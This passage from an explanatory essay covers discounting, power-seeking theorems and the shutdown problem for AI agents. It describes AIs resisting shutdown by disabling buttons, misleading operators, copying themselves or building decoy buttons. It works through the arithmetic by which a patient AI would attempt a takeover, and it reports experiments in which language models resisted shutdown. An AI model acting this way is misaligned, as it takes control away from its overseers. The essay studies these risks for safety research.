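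Patience also affects how often the agent chooses to shut down. When rewards are random, an agent with a gamma near 0 chooses shutdown a third of the time, because it compares only the rewards of the three states it can reach next. With a gamma near 1, it chooses the right-hand room about 47% of the time, the left-hand room 29% and shutdown 24%.

### Results for every discount factor and for patient agents

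These percentages depend on rewards being random numbers between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues wanted results that didn't rely on one distribution, so they looked at what happens when states swap rewards. If both states in the left-hand room have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent goes left. If the two rooms then swap rewards, it goes right. The same swap turns any reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left.

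Some reward functions favour the right both before and after the swap. If both upper states have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, the agent goes right because it can stay in the upper state there, and swapping the rooms' rewards changes nothing. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the right as favour the left. The paper uses "most" in this sense when it says that most reward functions favour an option.

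The general version of this result holds at every gamma from 0 to 1, though at exactly 0 the two options can tie. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the action that keeps more futures open tends to be optimal and to lead to states with more POWER. But real environments rarely have this exact symmetry, which the paper describes as hard to satisfy.

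The results that apply to more realistic environments assume that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, or that gamma equals 1. Only the states where the agent can end up then matter, however it gets there. If one group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour the larger group. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost ends up on a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. An optimal player therefore stays alive under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

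As the previous section showed, an agent that maximises its long-run average ignores any finite loss. In the seizure model, such an agent would give the lost years of output no weight, so it is unsurprising that the broadest results apply to this kind of agent. Those results do not show that an agent with a gamma of 0.9 would behave the same way.

POWER changes smoothly with gamma, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at a gamma of 1 also does so when gamma is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave for later work whether their results about which actions are optimal also extend to values of gamma near 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents with a gamma near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about patience and shutdown, which the next section covers.

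### Reversible moves and quick gains

Patient agents have little reason to care about moves they can easily undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99, but it can be as large as 0.5 when γ is 0.5. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one at the next step, and a delay of one step matters little to a patient agent.

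A setback matters more when it takes longer to reverse. If getting back takes 100 steps, an agent with a gamma of 0.99 could lose up to about 63% of the range. A patient agent would therefore mostly try to avoid losses that are permanent or slow to reverse, such as the destruction of its only copy. It might not object to waiting in a corner of a room, since it could leave later.

A short-sighted agent can still have an incentive to seek power, because some power is useful right away. Suppose the agent can enter either a hall or a corridor. The hall has three doors, each leading to a different state for one step and then to the same permanent shutdown. The corridor takes one step to walk through and leads to ten states where the agent can stay forever. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, then as gamma goes from near 0 to near 1, the hall's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while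 that of the corridor's entrance rises from 1/2 to 10/11. The hall has more POWER at any gamma below about 0.38.

An AI with a short horizon might ignore a ten-year plan to control an industry but take over a neighbouring computer to finish a job this afternoon. Shortening its horizon would change which kinds of power it sought, but power it gained quickly could still harm people.

### Does the argument show that AI would be dangerous?

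The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but doubts that existing arguments show that AIs would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

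Thorstad's first objection to the theorems is premise shifting, meaning that they establish something other than what the argument for catastrophe needs. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. By their definition, an AI gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might include saving whales. Disempowering people could even reduce the AI's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

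Defenders can reply that people would often be an obstacle to an AI's goals, because people control the electricity, the factories and the off switch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result suggests that an AI that doesn't care what happens to people will take these things when it would gain more than it would lose. That seems a good reason to worry about such an AI, but it depends on the AI's goals and on what it could gain, and a theorem about options doesn't establish either.

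*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) repeats this complaint and also asks whether designers could easily remove the threat, which Thorstad calls the problem of threat durability. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real AIs would go there, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. Otherwise, counting states is also a poor way to predict what they would do about shutdown.

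One reply is to count only differences that matter to the AI's goal. An AI that wants a factory to produce more cars gives every state in Dreamland the same value as shutdown, because none of them contains any extra cars. Outside Dreamland, its actions could lead to many different levels of production, so it is reasonable to expect the AI to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. But this reply gives up some of the theorem's generality, because the conclusion depends on what kinds of goals AIs will have.

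Thorstad's other main objection in 2026, which he calls motivational inertness, is that rearranged rewards do not motivate anyone. An AI that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. He compares this with helping an old woman across the street. If he valued robbing her as much as he actually values helping her, he would rob her. It doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way, or that he is likely to rob her.

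Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that useful training methods are often "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward, can make them produce agents that pursue very different outcomes. He extends the theorems to many such methods, including some that produce far-from-optimal agents, and finds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. On this account, the rearrangements describe AIs that a developer might have trained instead.

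This answers part of the objection, because it connects the rearrangements to something developers choose. However, developers don't choose settings at random. They can test an AI and retrain it if they dislike the result, so the share of settings that leads to power-seeking is not the probability that a deployed AI will seek power. The theorems give developers a reason to be careful, but they can't show how often careful developers will still produce an AI that seeks power.

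Thorstad also thinks that modern AIs understand too much about morality to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that an AI must take instructions literally, although a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an AI would do during a long task in which it could gain real power.

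Even an AI with some concern for people may be more dangerous if it is patient. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for the possibility that an AI could gain so much of something else it values that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A longer horizon makes this easier. Suppose the AI in the seizure model counts an attempt to take over as a single harm of 10,000 units. At a discount rate of 5%, the ten-year attempt would gain it only about 1,190 units more than ordinary work, so it does not make the attempt. If it is time-neutral and expects to run for 1,000 years, the attempt would gain it 98,000 units more, so it tries to take over.

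Designers could forbid the AI from taking over, however much it would gain. They could also have it count the harm for every year in which people remain without control. If a successful takeover brought the AI 1,000 units of utility a year but also counted as 2,000 units of harm a year, the AI would not attempt it, whatever its discount rate.

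## Patience and resistance to shutdown

People could tolerate a good deal of power-seeking in an AI if they could always switch it off. They can always switch off MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, because it has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it. An AI that understood its situation and could act in the world might disable the off switch, talk its operators out of using it, or copy itself to another server.

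Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes what designers would want instead. They would want an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Meeting only the first two conditions would not solve the problem, because developers might prefer to build a useful agent that was impossible to stop.

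### The first two theorems

Suppose an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers what happens without a press will try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of what it likes more, and does not object to tampering itself.

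The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an AI that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it were indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one, it would have to prefer 4 in a short run to 4 in a long one, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. That allows indifference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so in at least 30 the agent has a reason to influence the button.

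### The Third Theorem

Tampering usually requires an agent to give something up, which the First Theorem does not account for. An agent that spends an hour disabling a shutdown button loses time it could have used to find facts, and this loss might be enough to deter it. The Third Theorem relates an agent's patience to how much it will give up in order to tamper.

Thornley writes a trajectory (the full course of events) as a list of the utilities at each step. If someone presses the button, the list ends in "shutdown". For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets 6 units of utility at step 1, gets 2 at step 2, and shuts down at step 3. In the conditions below, a, b and c are possibly empty stretches of utilities, and i and j are the utilities at two single steps. The amount e is a sacrifice at the earlier step, and k and l are rates of exchange between the two steps.

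- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else it could choose.
- **Pareto Indifference:** the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
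- **Patience:** the agent ranks ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ above ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, and it ranks ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ below ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩.

In other words, a patient agent will give up e units now to gain ke later, and will refuse e extra units now if they would cost it le later. For any numbers that make the Patience condition true, the theorem states that at least one of these holds:

- (A) The agent prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩.
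- (B) The agent prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

The agent would sacrifice e units to avoid a later shutdown under (A) and to cause one under (B). The proof compares carrying on, ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, with stopping, ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. We can describe both by their utilities alone because of Pareto Indifference, and ignore any other options because of Option Set Independence.

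1. By Completeness, the agent prefers carrying on, prefers stopping, or is indifferent.
2. Suppose it prefers carrying on. By the first half of Patience, it likes ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ even more than carrying on. By Transitivity, it prefers that trajectory to stopping, which is (A).
3. Suppose it prefers stopping. By the second half of Patience, it prefers carrying on to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers stopping to that trajectory, which is (B).
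4. If it is indifferent, both chains of reasoning work, so (A) and (B) both hold.

To be of much use, the fact-finding AI should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because an extra step without facts makes no difference to it. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2.

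### The price of a shutdown

If this AI discounts exponentially and assigns shutdown a value of zero, it will give up at most 101 × γⁿ for 101 facts that arrive n steps later. The table shows this maximum for a few values of γ.

| Gamma | Facts arrive 1 step later | Facts arrive 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 1 (time-neutral) | 101 | 101 |

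The same discounting also limits what the AI will give up for later results in its ordinary work. With a gamma of 0.5, it wouldn't give up even one fact to find 101 facts ten steps later, whether that required setting up an experiment or disabling a button that would otherwise stop it. If designers raise gamma enough that the AI runs the experiment, it will also give up more to keep running.

Avoiding shutdown is worth more if the AI expects to keep finding facts. With a gamma of 0.99 and 101 facts at every later step, it is worth about 10,000 facts. A time-neutral AI that expected to find facts at this rate forever would give up any finite number of facts to avoid shutdown.

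The theorem shows which trades an agent would accept, but not that such trades will exist. If disabling the button used up resources worth 200 facts, an AI with only 101 facts to gain would leave it alone. Thornley regards the key question for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe through impatience as whether people can ensure that tampering takes more resources than the AI would give up. That seems hardest with the most capable AIs, which would presumably find ways to tamper that take fewer resources.

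Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start with a goal that would lead an agent to shut down in an unfamiliar situation, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent could keep returning. If the discount factor gamma is close enough to 1, the agent with the swapped goal won't shut down, because it expects to visit the rewarding state many times. They assume training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, so if there are many states the agent could keep returning to, few of the possible goals favour shutdown.

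Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Modern AIs also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly.

### Which condition could designers give up?

An agent that is certain not to tamper must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, Thornley therefore asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would make the agent safe to shut down.

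Giving up Transitivity looks unpromising. An agent with circular preferences might still be useful, but it is hard to see why those preferences would keep it from interfering with the shutdown button.

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 adding a correcting term to the agent's utility that varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. The agent's preferences then depend on the options it has, which violates Option Set Independence. Thornley sees some promise in this approach, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents would still fail to be shutdownable.

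An agent that objected to tampering as such would violate Pareto Indifference, since it would care how it came to keep running as well as how much utility it got. Designers could penalise tampering during training, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of the result. An AI that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, mislead its operators or get another AI to interfere. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak if the AI later saw an unusually good opportunity. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient AI will invest more in looking for a method that its training didn't cover.

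Designers could also give up Patience, but this would make the agent less useful. Thornley expects that an agent that cared only about its next action would appear to be "flailing wildly".

Completeness seems less essential to useful work. People often have no preference between two careers, and still have none if one of them comes with an extra £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer that career. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and an agent with any such gap violates Completeness.

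### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers 5 facts to 4 if it runs for the same time in both cases, but has no preference between 5 facts in a short run and 500 in a long one.

The fact-finding AI can then be patient without wanting to run for longer. It still prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because both last two steps. But it now has a gap between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, where before it was indifferent. Indifference would have committed it to preferring ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, but a gap doesn't, so the argument that it would give up 50 facts to delay shutdown fails. The AI could even be time-neutral about the facts it finds within a run of a given length.

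Real agents rarely know how long they will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a principle he calls Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but treats the probabilities of different lengths as fixed, as if nothing it did could change them. Suppose an AI will run for either one hour or ten and can choose one of three actions:

| Action | Facts in 1 hour | Facts in 10 hours | Chance of 10 hours | Expected facts | Expected facts if the chance stays at 50% |
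|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| Tamper with the button | 9 | 95 | 90% | 86 | 52 |
| Build a better search tool | 8 | 150 | 50% | 79 | 79 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the fifth column and tampers, while a neutral agent chooses by the last column and builds the tool. The neutral agent gives up two facts in the short run for the chance of 50 more in the long run, but it won't give up anything to make the long run more likely.

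However, neutrality doesn't stop the AI from doing something harmful that helps it no matter how long it runs. If disabling the button also freed some computing power, so that the AI found 11 facts in one hour and 110 in ten, a neutral AI would disable it. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that such an AI might also create other agents if that seemed worthwhile for every length of run. The defender adds that the AI wouldn't hide them just to run longer, so people would probably notice. But an AI might have other reasons to hide them.

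Another worry is that the gaps in the AI's preferences might close in practice, so that it ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* call this "trammelling".

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2025) tests a way to train such agents. The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. The game ends after a set number of moves unless the agent presses a button that delays the end. The reward for a coin is its value as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length, so long games don't earn a larger reward just because they offer more coins. The agent plays each grid many times, and the reward shrinks each time it repeats a length it has already chosen.

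The agent's best strategy is to choose each trajectory length about equally often and collect as many coins as possible at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues call the method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The reward is discounted for repeating a length, not for delay. The simple agents in their experiment learned this strategy.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved on to neural networks and tested the agents on grids they had not seen in training. The agents were trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. A later version added two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks. Usefulness is the share of coins or points available at the chosen length that the agent collects. Neutrality is 0 if the agent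 always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two lengths.

| System | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the grid agents to become more useful. They suggest that choosing randomly between lengths kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

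These scores don't yet show that the agents would accept shutdown. In the grids, a perfectly neutral agent still presses the delay button half the time. It matters more whether an agent that is unsure how long it will run will accept a lower score at each length to change the odds. The later version tested this with 500 new questions resembling the choice between working normally and tampering in the example above, where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. After training, the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, the share of cases in which the model influenced a human overseer fell from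 91% to 47%.

The training questions involved no uncertainty about length, so the models did generalize some of what they learned to a new kind of choice. But a 23% probability of tampering is still far from zero. A system that always gave its most likely answer would almost never tamper on these questions, but one that chose at random in proportion to its probabilities would do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. The scores were also made up, so the models had nothing to gain by resisting.

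POST is meant as a backstop for an AI whose other goals have turned out badly, so it is useful only if designers can instil it more reliably than good goals. Thornley thinks they can, because POST is a fairly simple condition and trainers can easily see which trajectory length an agent chose. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad thinks this whole line of work may address the wrong problem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a conditional preference for dropping it when asked. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only what an AI would do if nobody had asked it to shut down, and that a request could change its choice in two ways.

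One reply is that the AI may learn something from the request. If people urgently want to stop it, it has reason to think that carrying on could be disastrous. The second reply is that an AI that respects people's wishes may dislike ignoring a request, even if it doesn't mind tampering with a button nobody has asked it to leave alone. Thorstad does not discuss the Third Theorem, but the second reply would also apply to it, because such an AI violates Pareto Indifference.

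For an AI that shares people's concerns, patience can make shutdown more attractive. Suppose such an AI does 1 unit of good a year, and a shutdown request leads it to believe that carrying on will also cause an expected 10 units of harm a year, starting in 50 years. At a pure discount rate of 5% a year, it counts the harm as about 0.9 units for each unit of good, so it carries on. At 1%, it counts the harm as about 6 units, so it shuts down.

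But a request has the opposite effect on an AI that cares only about finding facts. If it thought there was a 1% chance that someone would press the button and stop it from finding 101 facts, preventing this would be worth about 1 fact. If a request raised the chance to 90%, prevention would be worth about 91. Thorstad accepts that his reply fails if AIs are largely unconcerned with what people want, but says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that AIs will be like this, not just assume it. This is a fair criticism of treating the theorems as evidence of catastrophe, but it is less persuasive as advice to designers, who want a shutdown button mainly in case they have failed to make the AI care what people want.

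Experiments give Thorstad some support by showing that a clear request changes what many models do, at least when little is at stake. He describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

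Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents perform too badly. In a game with 1 coin in the short version and 1,000 in the long one, an ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 1,000 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages about 500. The number of coins lost can grow without limit, although with two lengths it is never more than half of what the agent could have collected. The agent's usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

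A neutral AI may lose less performance outside such games, because people can usually decide how long an AI should run. If a long run is worth 1,000 coins, its operators can leave it on, and a neutral AI will then do its best with the time. It would lose more when it has to keep itself going. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to detour to recharge. If only a shutdown by people counts, it will recharge, because that allows it to deliver more parcels before they switch it off. Designers could therefore avoid part of the loss by counting only shutdowns by people as the end of a run, but they would have to make sure the AI learned the same definition.

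## Discounting that makes an agent reverse its own plans

The agents in the takeover and shutdown examples keep to their plans, whether they are patient or impatient. Some other discounting agents prefer one plan now and a different one when the time comes to act, even if they have learned nothing in between.

Suppose an agent gives a dollar that arrives t days from now a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t), and its utility is proportional to dollars. It can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. The table shows how much it values each offer as the days pass.

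| Day of comparison | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 28 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| 30 | 100 | 91.7 |

Until day 25 the agent plans to wait for the $110, and after that it wants the $100. This is a preference reversal, and Lattimore and Hutter note that many people make the same switch when offered these sums. An exponential discounter never switches, because each day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, gamma. It prefers the $110 on every day if gamma is above about 0.91, and the $100 on every day if gamma is lower.

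Hyperbolic weights don't always lead to a reversal, because they can also express uncertainty about risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes an agent that faces a constant risk of losing a reward but doesn't know how large the risk is. With suitable initial beliefs, the chance that the reward survives for t days is exactly 1/(1 + 0.2t). On day 0 the agent expects a 17% chance of losing the reward within a day. If the reward is still there on day 30, the agent concludes that the risk is probably small and expects only a 2.8% chance of losing it by day 31. It now values the $110 at about $107, so it waits as planned. An agent that uses the same weights as a pure time preference has no risk to learn about, so on day 30 it again discounts a one-day delay by 17%.

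### Which discount functions are time-consistent

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which agents avoid such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to utility at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number α such that:

d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

An agent is sure to keep to its plans only if its later discount weights are a rescaling of its original ones. Rescaling is also sufficient, because it doesn't change how the agent ranks plans and so gives it no reason to switch.

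For the other direction, let the agent choose between a utility of r₁ at step t₁ and r₂ at a later step t₂. At step k, it prefers the earlier utility if r₁/r₂ is greater than d(k, t₂)/d(k, t₁). If this ratio of weights is different at step 1, we can choose r₁ and r₂ so that r₁/r₂ lies between the two values, and the agent will change its mind. A consistent agent must therefore have the same ratio at both steps for every pair of dates, which means that one set of weights is a multiple of the other. (A date with zero weight at step 1 must also have zero weight at step k.) In the dollar example, the ratio for days 30 and 31 is 0.97 on day 0 and 0.83 on day 30. The ratio of the rewards, 100/110 or about 0.91, lies between them.

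A fixed end date passes this test. If the date is the end of 2040, the agent gives 2039 a weight of 1 and 2041 a weight of 0, whether it is planning in 2030 or in 2039. A ten-year sliding window fails the test because the agent gives 2045 a weight of 0 in 2030 but a weight of 1 in 2039, and no multiple of 0 equals 1.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only consistent rule. Let D(k) be the weight on a step k steps away, with D(0) = 1. When an agent reaches the first of two consecutive steps, the ratio of the second step's weight to the first's is D(1)/D(0). One step earlier the ratio was D(2)/D(1), and one step before that it was D(3)/D(2). If the agent is consistent, all these ratios equal the same number, γ, so D(k) = γ^k. A time-neutral agent has γ = 1.

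Discounting at a falling rate can therefore be consistent if the rate depends on the date rather than the delay. Suppose a government in 2030 discounts at 3% for 30 years and at 2% after that. If the lower rate always starts in 2060, the government has no reason to abandon its plans. If each new government restarts the 30 years, it may cancel projects that its predecessor approved, even though the projects have not changed. The power discounting described earlier, in which the weight depends on the agent's age, is consistent for the same reason.

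Small inconsistencies usually do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as the utility, by its original weights, that the agent loses by acting on its changing weights. They prove that this loss is at most roughly the sum of all the step-to-step changes in the weights. Rounding errors in a computer's copy of gamma therefore won't cause serious reversals. But the changes can add up over a long life. In one of their examples, the weights at any two steps differ by a total of δ, and the agent loses nearly δ for every step it lives.

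### Waiting forever

Large inconsistencies can make an agent lose everything. In an example from the same paper, an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), where t is the number of steps it has waited. The reward starts at 1/2 and rises towards 1. The table shows what the reward at each step is worth at the start to an exponential discounter with a gamma of 0.9.

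| Steps waited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Value at the start | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.583 | 0.547 |

This agent plans to stop at t = 2. When it gets there, it compares 0.75 now with 0.72 for waiting one more step, and it stops.

At the start, an agent with a two-step sliding window compares a reward of 1/2 for stopping now with 2/3 for stopping at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The reward for stopping one step later is always higher, so the agent never stops and earns nothing. A longer window doesn't help, because an agent with a 100-step window always plans to stop 99 steps from now.

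The immortal wine drinker in an earlier section may also wait forever, but he would do so because, being time-neutral, he has no best day to open the bottle. The agent with the sliding window has a best plan at every step but abandons it at the next. If it had a fixed end date instead, it would wait until the last step that counted and then collect its reward.

Designers already use sliding windows in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. A superintelligent agent that could invest resources would encounter such rewards much more often, since many investments are worth slightly more if held for another year.

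Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent that kept putting off a larger reward. They based it on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, but gave it full knowledge of its environment so that only its discounting and planning method could affect its choices. The agent had the choice described earlier, between 4 units at every step and 1,000 units for waiting six steps. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, it planned at each of 200 steps to take 4 units now and start waiting for the 1,000 at the next step. It never started waiting, so it earned only the small reward.

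The simulation is weak evidence that hyperbolic discounting caused the delay. By the paper's formula, starting at once should have been worth about 100 units to this agent and starting one step later about 89, so it had no reason to wait. The agent also became more far-sighted as κ rose, although a higher κ gives later rewards less weight. The planning method may have contributed. The agent followed its plans at the ten other values of κ between 1 and 3, and at every gamma tested with exponential discounting.

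Under power discounting, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one in between, and eventually pursued only the large one. It collected 15,412 units, less than half of what an agent that always waited would have earned. Lamont and colleagues compared each action with the agent's plan from one step before and found no reversals, so an agent can become much more patient with age and still be time-consistent.

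### Naive, foresighted and precommitting agents

What an inconsistent agent does depends on whether it expects its own reversals and whether it can prevent them. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three ways of acting:

- A naive agent makes the best plan by its current weights and assumes that it will follow it.
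- A foresighted agent (they call it "sophisticated") predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action now, given those predictions.
- A precommitting agent ("resolute") makes the best plan at the start and follows it, whatever it would prefer later.

Their example is an agent deciding whether to join a gym and exercise. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has −16, and enjoying the results one step after that has 30. The agent can also go home at any point before exercising, which has a utility of 0. If the agent weights utility t steps away by 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

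The table compares what the agents do in the gym example and what they earn in the waiting example with a two-step window.

| Agent | At the gym | Value at the start | Reward in the waiting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Foresighted | Goes home at once | 0 | 1/2 or 2/3 |
| Precommitting | Joins and exercises | 1 | 2/3 |

The agent with foresight avoids the membership fee but doesn't get any fitter. Skalse and Abate prove that all three agents would behave the same way under exponential discounting.

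The foresighted agent has two possible rewards in the waiting example because its best action depends on what it expects of itself. If it expects to stop at the next step, it should wait, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. If it expects to wait at the next step, any later reward lies outside its window, so it should stop now. Lattimore and Hutter find two patterns that fit these expectations, in which the agent is disposed to stop either at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered one. Knowing the agent's discount function and that it has foresight isn't enough to predict which pattern it will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

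Moghimi and colleagues built learning agents that precommit. An earlier method for hyperbolic discounting restarted the agent's objective at every step by applying the same discount weights afresh. The new agents track elapsed time and keep using the weights from the start of the game. After training on 50 Atari video games, the precommitting agents outperformed the restarting ones in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. They kept a considerable advantage over a restarting agent that was also given the elapsed time, so access to that information doesn't explain the result.

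Greater patience might explain part of it. Hyperbolic weights fall ever more slowly, so a precommitting agent becomes more patient as the game goes on, while a restarting agent stays as impatient as it was at the start. In a game that rewards long-term play, this could raise the precommitting agent's score even if consistency had no value in itself.

Inconsistency also makes it harder for an AI to learn what someone wants by watching them. If a woman joins a gym and never goes, she may care little about her fitness, or she may care a lot and keep putting off exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguities can remain even after unlimited observation of a person who doesn't discount exponentially. In nearly every environment, at least two sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, but an AI that weighed the next step differently from the person would need a different plan for each.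 An AI trying to serve her long-term interests would need other evidence, such as what she says she wants.

### Paying to reverse a choice

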